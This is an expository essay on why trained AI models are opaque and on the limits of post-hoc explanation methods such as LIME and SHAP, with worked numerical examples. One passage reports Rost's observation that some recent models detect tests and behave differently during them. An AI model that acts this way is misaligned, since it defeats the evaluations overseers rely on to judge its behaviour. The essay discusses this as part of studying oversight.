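The results page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the effects on the economy. It also reports that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

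The average fell partly because the test changed. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, made several of them harder to meet, and scored four companies for the first time. The rise in 2024 was also partly due to method, because the researchers first asked companies to submit reports that year. But there is evidence that companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

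A company can publish its model's weights and still score poorly on the Index, as DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) did. Outsiders can download these models and run as many tests as they like, but they know little about the training data. Conversely, a company could earn every point with a model that nobody, including its own engineers, understands.

Companies also increasingly disclose information to selected recipients instead of the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws are both moving in this direction, and argues that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust and accountability that public disclosure makes possible. As with the trusted auditor in Burrell's discussion of secrecy, private disclosure can work well for the recipient, but everyone else has to rely on the recipient's word.

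COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict reoffending, is a case where disclosure would be enough to remove the opacity. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it but required written warnings about its limitations and barred them from treating its score as decisive. The court could not check the method. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that anyone with statistical training could assess the model if they had access to it, and cites research in which COMPAS predicted reoffending only marginally better than untrained volunteers.

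Rost adapts Burrell's typology to government oversight of AI systems, and he thinks disclosure becomes less effective as the systems become more capable. Some recent models can detect tests and behave differently during them. An inspector with all of such a model's weights and training logs could still be wrong about how it will act after the test. Rost bases his claim about disclosure on six cases he rated himself and offers it as a hypothesis for other researchers to check. He acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of greater capability from that of weaker rules, because the most capable models in his sample are the ones governed by voluntary commitments.

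## Why trained models are hard to comprehend

Even developers who can inspect every weight and calculation in a large network may not know why it gave a particular output, because of the mismatch Burrell described. Philosophers had already encountered a version of this problem in computer simulations, and their terms help describe what the developers are missing.

### What full access leaves out

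*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not, at the time, know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given their nature. A secret loan formula is opaque to an applicant only until someone shows it to them, but a large network performs so many calculations for each output that nobody could retrace them all in a lifetime.

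Whether someone can comprehend a process depends largely on which of its elements count as relevant, and Humphreys lets this vary from person to person. One reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Suppose a supermarket chain's computer adds up a billion receipts. Nobody could check every addition by hand, but anyone can understand the program, because "it adds up the receipts" describes all of them. Length alone therefore doesn't make a process incomprehensible. For most large networks, nobody has a similarly simple sentence that covers all the steps.

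The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, locates the gap more precisely by dividing knowledge of a program into three levels:

| Level | What a person knows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The algorithm, meaning the general rules that turn inputs into outputs | Programmers patch a climate model until it works, and lose track of which rules it now follows. |
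| Structural | How the code carries out the algorithm | Cosmologists found coding errors in standard software only when they compared the results of two packages. |
| Run | What happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data | Cosmic rays corrupt the data on a balloon-borne telescope, although the code is correct. |

A neural network is opaque at the functional level. Creel points out that machine learning involves two algorithms. Developers wrote and understand well the one that adjusts the weights, but nobody can state the rules of the one the network learns for sorting its inputs. The structure is easier to see, at least in smaller networks, where a person with the weights and an image could work out how each neuron will respond.

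People can also learn about the run. In 2015, researchers at Google generated pictures of the features one of their networks used to recognize dumbbells, and the pictures included arms. The training photographs had probably shown people lifting the weights. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency, since the researchers learned something about their data that they had not noticed.

She holds that a program can be opaque even if a person can follow the steps from one input to one output. The person might have traced an easy path, such as one that leads straight to an error message, while the rest of the program is too complicated to trace. A trace may also only reproduce the answer. A clerk who somehow retraced every calculation behind a network's loan refusal would confirm the refusal, but might still not know what the network would do with the next application.

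### Weights that interact

One cause of this difficulty is that the weights in a network do not act separately. An invented network with two neurons is enough to show it:

A = income in thousands − 20 × missed payments − 30, or zero if that is negative

B = income in thousands − 50, or zero if that is negative

score = A − B

The weight on missed payments is −20, so it might seem that a missed payment costs 20 points. The actual cost depends on the applicant's income:

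| Income (thousands) | Score with no missed payments | Score with one missed payment | Cost of the missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Income has an equally odd effect. For applicants with clean records, an extra thousand adds one point at an income of 40 thousand and nothing at 60 thousand, because above 50 thousand neuron B cancels any further rise in neuron A. No single weight shows this, so a reader has to consider both neurons together.

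Each neuron of this type outputs either zero or a positive number, and for any fixed combination of zero and positive neurons, the network reduces to an ordinary weighted sum. Two neurons allow at most four combinations. A network with 25 such neurons, the number in Burrell's digit recogniser, can have up to 2²⁵, or about 34 million. Someone who wanted to read this network the way a clerk reads the loan formula might have to read 34 million formulas and know which one applied to each image.

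Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that this kind of complexity is not unique to machine learning. A glass of water contains far more molecules than any network has weights, and brains are complicated too. But scientists can usually assign a question about them to a level, such as the molecule or the cell, and answer it there. With a network, it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from individual neurons, the interaction of layers, the training procedure, the data, or several of these.

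### Training rewards accuracy

Ordinary training only reduces a model's error. Two models with the same error are equally good by that measure, even if people find the weights of one much harder to read.

Suppose the lender adds a feature for late fees, and every past borrower paid exactly one fee per missed payment. Training could keep the weight of −0.5 on missed payments and give late fees a weight of zero, or it could give missed payments a weight of +4.5 and late fees a weight of −5. Both versions subtract half a point for each missed payment, so they make identical predictions about every past borrower. Yet someone reading the second version might conclude that the lender rewards people for missing payments. If the lender later stopped charging fees, the second version would add 4.5 points for each missed payment.

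Developers often add a penalty for large weights, which would rule out the second version here. But small weights are not necessarily meaningful, and the penalty does not make a network with millions of weights any easier to read.

Training can also produce a model that is accurate for reasons its developers would reject. Nguyen cites research in which image classifiers recognised cows much more readily against grass than on a beach. If cows nearly always stand on grass in the training photographs, relying on the grass helps to reduce the error, and training doesn't distinguish between the animal and its surroundings. The developers may discover the mistake only when the model is given photographs of cows in other settings.

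Nguyen adds a commercial reason why this situation has lasted. Better performance used to require better algorithms, and designing them took understanding. Now developers can often improve a network by giving it more data and computing power, without finding out how it works.

### Internal features without names

A person chose and named the features of the loan model. A deep network also computes its own features, which later layers use in place of the original input. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, contrasts the two kinds of feature with an example from psychiatry. A psychiatrist who helps prepare brain scans for a model may choose to measure cortical thickness, and colleagues can ask whether that is sensible. When the network constructs its own features from the pixels, it is hard to tell how the network built them or whether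 they correspond to anything psychiatrists care about.

People can try to name such a feature by looking at what activates it. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to photographs of a beach, a desert and a wheat field, and weakly to a snowfield and a child's sandpit. "Sand" explains the responses to the beach and the desert, but not to the wheat field or the sandpit. "A wide stretch of pale yellow ground" explains all five, but the response to a sixth photograph might not fit. The neuron computes a definite quantity from the pixels, but there may be no short English phrase that picks out the same images.

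Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, warn that a name chosen in this way can look like the model's own concept when the person explaining the model supplied it. They see a conflict between what makes language models powerful, structure spread across very many dimensions, and what people can use, a small set of stable factors they can check and change. The warning is fair, but not every label is arbitrary. If someone calls the neuron a detector of pale yellow ground, others can test the label on new photographs and reject it if it predicts the neuron's responses badly.

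### Superposition

Neurons would be much easier to name if each stood for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons match a single recognisable feature, but many others do not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of computer code and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

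The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours and two neurons. If red and blue each get their own neuron, none is left for a third colour. But the values of the two neurons can also be treated as the coordinates of a point on a plane, and all three colours can be represented if each is given its own direction on that plane.

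In one arrangement, the arrows for red, green and blue point away from the centre at equal angles of 120 degrees:

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair gives the values of neuron 1 and neuron 2, in that order. If several colours are present, the network adds their pairs. To measure how much of a colour is present, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the corresponding number in that colour's pair, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero. For pure red, the green reading is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes zero.

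| Colours present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two neurons store three colours perfectly if only one colour appears at a time. When red and green appear together, each reads at half strength. When all three appear, they cancel out and the network cannot distinguish them from no colour. This loss of accuracy is called interference.

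The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each colour appears independently in 1 per cent of inputs, two or more coincide in about 1 per cent of the inputs that have any colour. If each appears in half of all inputs, two or more coincide in 57 per cent of them. Elhage and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. A network stored only the two most important features when all five were nearly always present, but stored more, with some interference, when the features were sparse.

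The neurons are confusing when inspected one by one. Neuron 1 is at −0.5 for both green and blue, and neuron 2 is positive for green, negative for blue and zero for red. Neither neuron matches an ordinary concept, although the network represents three ordinary colours. Both make sense once the reader knows the three arrows. Superposition therefore makes a network hard to read neuron by neuron, but it does not put the network's contents beyond human concepts. In a real network the arrows are not given, so researchers have had to develop methods for finding them.

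Squeezing three colours into two neurons also makes the whole network harder to understand. A later neuron that reads red from neuron 1 also picks up −0.5 whenever green is present. This is only a by-product of the squeezing, but a reader might mistake it for something the network has learned about red and green. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes such connections as a central obstacle to moving from explaining one output to explaining how the model behaves in general.

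These demonstrations show that superposition can produce polysemantic neurons. Because they use very small networks and artificial data, they don't establish that superposition is responsible for every confusing neuron in a large language model.

### Opacity in the learning process

Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that the training of a network is hard to understand in its own right. They accept that researchers have full access to the process, since the code, settings and data completely describe how every weight will change. But in their view, researchers cannot anticipate, even roughly, how training will go without running it. Stein and Raidl attribute this to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems.

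One reason trained models are hard to comprehend is sensitivity to the starting point. A simple rule that biologists use for animal populations illustrates this. The rule repeatedly replaces a number x, between 0 and 1, with 4x(1 − x). If x starts at 0.51, the tenth result is about 0.53, but if x starts at 0.52, it is about 0.996.

In a neural network, the exact starting weights matter less than the method of choosing them. Some neurons pass the weighted sum of their inputs through a curve called the hyperbolic tangent, which is steep near zero and almost flat further out. Training changes a weight in proportion to this steepness. At a sum of 5, the curve is about 1/5,500 as steep as at zero, so if the starting weights are too large, many neurons may hardly learn. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment with this type of neuron in which two ways of drawing the starting weights led to error rates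 that differed by about 12 percentage points. In another study, one method produced a working classifier, but training with a similar method never converged.

The next property is feedback. Training updates each weight by a simple rule:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The slope for a weight is how fast the error would rise if that weight increased, and it depends on the other weights. For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, and output a × b. The correct output is 6, the error is the squared difference, and the step size is 0.01. If a is 1 and b is 2, the output is too low and the update raises a to 1.16. If a is 1 and b is 8, the output is too high and the update lowers a to 0.68. Each change in a then alters the next update to b. Stein and Raidl suspect that this circularity, repeated across a whole network, is one reason researchers have struggled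 to find a usable theory of how individual weights move. Researchers have to rely on experiments instead, and some findings have not held up when others repeated the work.

Finally, training is sensitive to the data, including its order. In an early experiment, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Its later accuracy depended on whether it began with easy examples, such as squares and circles, and on when it moved to harder ones. In another experiment, researchers altered one training image so slightly that nobody could see the difference, not even a developer inspecting it, and the model changed its answers on 16 of 30 test images. They had designed the alteration to cause errors, so ordinary small changes may matter much less.

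Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible" because these properties are central to learning, and removing them would fundamentally change how the systems learn. They add that reducing opacity might be unrealistic unless developers build interpretable systems from the start.

The premise is reasonable, since a network that was insensitive to its data would learn nothing. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can make a process less opaque by learning more about it, without changing it. For example, nobody could remove the population rule's sensitivity without replacing the rule, yet mathematicians understand the rule thoroughly. They can prove that from almost any starting value, the sequence spends a third of its time above 0.75.

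Something similar has begun to happen with training. The research on starting weights that Stein and Raidl cite also gave developers rules for choosing those weights. Nguyen describes mathematical theories of extremely wide networks that predict how the best step size changes as a network grows. He also points to scaling laws, formulas fitted to experiments that predict a network's final error from its size, data and computing power. These laws hold over many orders of magnitude. None of this work changes the sensitivity or the feedback.

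Stein and Raidl nearly concede the point when they recommend looking for the right level of coarse-graining, which means describing a system while ignoring its finer details. Ecologists do this when they predict the numbers of predators and prey without following each animal. Stein and Raidl also deny that learning opacity is a cognitive limitation, which is hard to reconcile with their standard of understanding. That standard is whether a scientist can foresee the main consequences without exact calculation, which surely depends on the scientist. A more modest version of their claim is still plausible, namely that people may always have to run the training to learn the final value of every weight in a large network.

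### Distinctions for which people have no concept

Another argument for lasting opacity concerns what networks represent. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign". Xeno-representations are the distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people cannot relate to their own concepts.

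The paper separates detecting a distinction from understanding it. Researchers could find a pattern of activity that recurs across many inputs, and observe that changing it changes the model's behaviour in the same way each time. They could number the pattern and study it without being able to say what it means. In one hypothetical example, a feature activates for a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that alters the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch in a computer program that changes its result. "A broken expectation" roughly describes all four, but the model might be using something more exact.

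Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility with a counting argument. Each property of a network's internal states corresponds to a way of dividing those states into the ones that have it and the ones that don't. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 possible states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, a number with 309 digits. If there are infinitely many states, as in the usual mathematical idealisation, there are more properties than finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description in any language.

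This shows very little about actual models. A row of ten light switches also has 1,024 states and just as many properties, but no one would conclude that it has foreign concepts. Pierucci and colleagues, whose examples are all invented, acknowledge this limit. They count a property as a representation only if the model reliably uses it, and they leave it to experiments to determine whether trained models contain representations that people cannot interpret.

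So far, researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside language models, such as places, sentiment and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues reply that researchers mostly look for familiar concepts, because many of their methods require them to specify a concept in advance. This is a good reason not to treat the search as complete, but it isn't evidence that models contain unfamiliar concepts. The closest evidence they cite is that programs trained to cooperate have developed signalling codes that work almost perfectly and that people find hard to interpret, though such codes could still express familiar concepts.

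### Whether the opacity is permanent

Xeno-representations, if they exist, involve concepts that people currently lack but might learn. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, where English has one. An English speaker can learn the distinction from a few paint samples. Scientific concepts such as entropy took far longer to develop, but students now learn them in a term. Pierucci and colleagues do not claim that unfamiliar representations must remain unknowable, and they hope researchers will progress from locating a representation to measuring it, then to translating part of it and, where possible, to understanding it.

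This may not always work. If a distinction depended on a thousand quantities at once, with no pattern among them, it might be impossible for anyone to hold in mind, however long they studied. Nguyen suggests that some computations in neural networks may have no short description that a person could comprehend. Those computations would be essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, because human nature would prevent us from understanding them.

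But people rarely need to know every relevant element. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits the way scientists treat other complicated things. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a record of every molecule in a glass of water would be only "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody could recognise the water's temperature or turbulence. Physicists understand water by ignoring most of what its molecules do. An auditor might likewise learn that a lender's network relies mainly on income and payment history and treats applicants from one district differently. That would be enough to start an investigation, even if the auditor knew almost none of the network's calculations.

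A coarse description is riskier for a network than for water, though. Temperature works as a summary because the differences between individual molecules average out. In a network, a small detail can decide the result. Nguyen notes that an imperceptible change to an image can make a classifier give a wrong answer with great confidence. The auditor's summary might be right about thousands of applicants but still be wrong about the next one, and there is not yet a general way to tell beforehand which details are safe to ignore.

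## Explanations of models that remain opaque

A lender that doesn't understand how its own network reaches decisions can still tell an applicant something true about one of them. It can run the trained model on altered versions of the application and report how the output changes. This explanation is post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after training and the model remains as opaque as before. The counterfactual about an income of 55 thousand is one example. Two other common methods, LIME and SHAP, give each feature a number for its importance, called a feature attribution.

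### How LIME explains one decision

Even a complicated curve looks nearly straight to someone who sees only a short piece of it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to build LIME, which imitates a model near a single input with a weighted sum much like the loan formula. To explain what an image classifier made of a photograph, LIME takes these steps:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels. (For text, it uses words instead of patches.)
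2. It makes many copies of the photograph and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It picks a small number of patches and finds the weighted sum of them that best matches the recorded outputs, with errors on the closest copies counting most.

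The numbers in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, π measures how close a copy is to the original, L measures how badly g imitates f on the copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made the penalty infinite for any g with more than a chosen number of features, so the list always stays short.

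"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, applies it to a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right 94 per cent of the time on test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. On web pages, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent.

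In another test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood on snow, and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then showed the same ten with LIME's explanations:

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
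| Students who mentioned snow as a possible factor | 12 | 25 |

Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look even without explanations, and the study had no control group to test this. Still, the change is large, and the explanation gave the students the information they needed to reject the classifier.

The students had learned much less about how the classifier worked. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. A student who had concluded that it detected snow would not have expected it to label a husky on pale sand a wolf.

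LIME also has limits that its inventors acknowledge. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain that, because the tone covers the whole picture. If a model's output is highly non-linear even close to the input, no weighted sum will match it well, though LIME can measure and report the mismatch. LIME did find more than 90 per cent of the important features in tests on simple classifiers where the researchers already knew those features. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the simple model introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

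### How SHAP shares out a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output. For example, if a model scores applicants, someone could learn an applicant's features one at a time and update the expected score after each. Each feature gets credit for the change it causes. Since the credit can depend on the order, SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

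The formula for feature i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- φᵢ, the Greek letter phi with an index, is the credit that feature i receives.
- n is the number of features.
- S is any set of features that does not include i, from the empty set to all the others, and |S| is the number of features in it.
- f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, and f(S and i) is the expected output once feature i is known too.
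- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns 50 thousand, has missed 0.4 payments and has spent six years in the job, which gives an average score of 2.4. The refused applicant scored 1.4, one point less, and SHAP divides up that point:

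| Feature | Applicant | Average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | 0.04 × (−10) = −0.4 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.4 | −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3 |
| Years in job | 3 | 6 | 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3 |

The applicant's three years in the job added 0.3 to the score, but the SHAP value for those years is negative because the average applicant has more years in the job. If the comparison group were recent graduates, the same three years might have a positive SHAP value.

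Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form with three properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference they are meant to explain. Second, a feature that is missing from the input gets no credit. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its credit does not fall. LIME's usual settings can violate the first or third property. Exact Shapley values can take a long time to compute, because 30 features have more than a billion subsets. SHAP software therefore usually estimates them. One version fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but weights the copies of the input differently.

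### One multiplication, three correct answers

A tiny model shows how much depends on the question behind an attribution. Suppose a bank's online form accepts an application only if the applicant has uploaded proof of identity (x1) and proof of address (x2). Each is 1 if the document is there and 0 if it is not, and the model is

f = x1 × x2

An applicant who uploads both documents gives the input (1, 1) and the output 1. The baseline for comparison is an empty form, (0, 0), with the output 0. There are at least three reasonable ways to say how important each document was:

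| Question | Proof of identity | Proof of address |
|---|---|---|
| How much would the output fall without this document? | 1 | 1 |
| How much would this document alone add to an empty form? | 0 | 0 |
| What is its Shapley value? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value of x1 is a sum over two sets. If S is empty, its weight is 0! × 1! / 2! = 0.5, and adding x1 leaves the output at 0. If S contains x2, the weight is again 0.5, and adding x1 changes the output from 0 to 1. The total is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

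Every number in the table is correct. Someone about to delete a document needs the first row, and someone with an empty form and only one document available needs the second. The Shapley value divides the credit evenly but does not predict the effect of any single change, because no upload changes this output by half.

LIME can give almost any answer between the first row and the third. Suppose it tries all four combinations of documents, and each missing document multiplies a copy's weight by w. The best-fitting weighted sum, with a constant, then gives each document an importance of 1/(1 + w). With w = 1, all copies count equally and the answer is 0.5. With w = 0.1 it is about 0.91, and it approaches 1 as w shrinks. SHAP's answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose half of all applicants upload each document, independently of the other. If SHAP compares the applicant with this average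 instead of an empty form, each document gets 0.375.

This model is transparent, since anyone can understand a multiplication. But a person given only the two Shapley values of 0.5 could not reconstruct it, because the model f = (x1 + x2) / 2 gives the same values for the same input and baseline. In that second model, each document adds half a point by itself.

### Approximations as scientific models

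Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such simplified accounts to scientific models. Engineers use Newton's physics because it is simple and accurate enough for most of their work, and they know it fails at very high precision on very large or small scales. It would mislead someone who took it for the complete truth. Similarly, an analyst who knows where LIME's weighted sum stops working can use it to answer "what if" questions about a network, but an applicant who receives the same sum as "the explanation" will probably not know it has limits.

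The difficulty comes from a three-way trade-off between how simple the approximation is, how large a range of inputs it covers, and how accurate it is there. The invented network with two neurons in the previous section shows the trade-off. For applicants with no missed payments, its score rises by one point per thousand of income from 30 to 50 thousand and then stays at 20. Two straight lines can approximate it:

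| Income (thousands) | Network's score | Income − 30 | 0.5 × income − 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| 70 | 20 | 40 | 24 |

The first line is exact for incomes up to 50 thousand but useless above that. The second covers the whole range but is off by as much as six points. "Income minus 30, up to a maximum of 20" is right in every row but needs an extra condition. One condition adds little complexity, but an accurate explanation of a large network might need thousands.

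An example from Miller shows two ways in which giving each feature a single weight can fail. A person who hears that an insect has six legs and four wings may take it for a bee. If it has three wings, it is probably a bee that lost one, but if it has two, it may be a fly. The importance of wings therefore depends on the size of the change. To believe that it is a spider, the person would need to hear both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings. The effect of each feature then depends on the other, which a weighted sum of legs and wings cannot capture.

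These methods also require a choice of what to compare the input with, and often no choice is neutral. A method can remove a word from an email, but it has to replace an applicant's salary with another figure. With images, comparing against plain grey makes grey pixels seem unimportant, while comparing against a blurred copy makes the classifier seem to ignore colour. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that none of the common ways of weighting the copies is better than the others in advance. They consider local approximations useful to experts for debugging but highly questionable for the people a decision affects.

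### A theorem about what attributions reveal

Expert users have reason for caution too. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate parts, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own part. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

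Even in a model with one feature, an attribution may not show how changing that feature would affect the score. Suppose a lender uses only income, an applicant who earns 40 thousand scores 1.4, and the average score is 2.4. Completeness requires attributions to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so the attribution for income must be −1.0. But around 40 thousand, the score might rise with income, or it might fall and start rising only at higher incomes. The attribution would be −1.0 in both cases, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether a raise would help.

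Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem persists with many features. For any two ways a model might behave near an input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that behaves each way, and both have the same attribution for the feature in question. Suppose a user tries to decide from attributions alone whether a score is rising or falling. Call the chance of being right about a rising model the specificity and the chance of being right about a falling one the sensitivity, each for the model on which the user does worst. Then

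specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A perfect test has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit. The theorem covers ordinary neural networks, because they can represent the bent lines the proof needs. It does not cover linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

This is a worst-case result, and real networks might not resemble the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether each method could tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the feature mattered at all. They found the true answers by moving one feature up and down by a tenth of its range and recording the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. On simple tables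 of data, LIME and methods based on the model's slope could do better. On images, every method was close to guessing, although each feature was a single pixel, which few users would ask about.

Misreadings of this type occur in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival outcome, but positive and negative effects may cancel to give such values. The remedy is to decide on the exact question and run the model many times on the relevant changes. A loan applicant who wants to know how a raise would affect the decision needs the model's output at several higher incomes, which a lender can easily supply.

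*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes giving credit to groups of features instead. For the bank's form, one could say that the two documents together contributed 1, which would be true and hard to misread.

### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and the results can conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-one had encountered conflicting explanations, for example when a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards granting it in another.

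The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For news articles, they compared the eleven words that each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of those words held the same position in both lists. On a network with only seven features, trained on COMPAS data, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods tended to reverse each other's rankings for some defendants. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95 per cent of their most important patches. This is partly to be expected, because both methods switch patches on and off and fit a weighted sum to the results.

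Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The bank's form gave three sets of importances, all correct. Disagreement becomes a problem when people treat the methods as rival answers to one question, as many seem to. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they handled such conflicts, in 86 per cent of the responses the practitioners either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no solution.

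Even a single method may give inconsistent results. In an informal comparison on one small language model, Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, found that SHAP's results varied noticeably between runs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would reduce some confusion for users, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, so the paper sensibly treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks.

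### What recipients can predict

The students in the husky experiment could judge the classifier by spotting one bad feature. Predicting what a model will do next is harder. In Baer and colleagues' 2026 experiment, coloured overlays showed participants the model's attributions, but many did little better than guessing when predicting its behaviour, even when the overlays were perfectly accurate.

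An overlay showed participants which part of a line mattered, but they had to work out how that part determined the label. Similarly, a loan applicant who learns that income had an attribution of −0.4 knows that income mattered, but not how the score changes as income rises or whether income's effect depends on missed payments.

### The case for post-hoc explanation

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a philosophical argument based on a comparison with human experts. Experts often make good decisions and explain them afterwards, and studies of where they direct their attention suggest that these explanations are partly reconstructions. People trust experts anyway because of their track record. Oh argues that it would be inconsistent to demand a complete and literally true account from a model when nobody demands one from a doctor.

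The argument also relies on how science uses approximations. Suppose a diagnostic model is accurate and an attribution method suggests that the model depends on a particular protein. Researchers can treat this as a hypothesis about the disease and test it in a laboratory. If the results support the hypothesis, they have learned something about the disease, even if the attribution described the model imperfectly. Oh calls this standard "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that researchers state openly and check by experiment.

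This is a good defence of post-hoc methods as a source of ideas. But the comparison with doctors supports less than it seems to, because a good record justifies trusting a doctor's decisions, not the doctor's explanations of them. Oh also assumes that the explanation method does better than random attribution, which Bilodeau and colleagues found doubtful for some tasks, and limits the argument to scientific models that make predictions, excluding those that generate text. Most importantly, scientists can test an explanation in the laboratory afterwards, while someone refused a loan usually has no comparable way to test what the lender says. For decisions with such high stakes, Rudin would rather do without post-hoc explanations.

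### A language model's account of its own reasoning

A language model can explain itself in plain English that is easy to read, but readers can easily assume that the model knows how it reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, useful if it helps them reach their goal, and faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed. An explanation can have any of these without the others. For example, "because of the snow" was a more or less faithful explanation of the wolf classifier's output, even though snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf.

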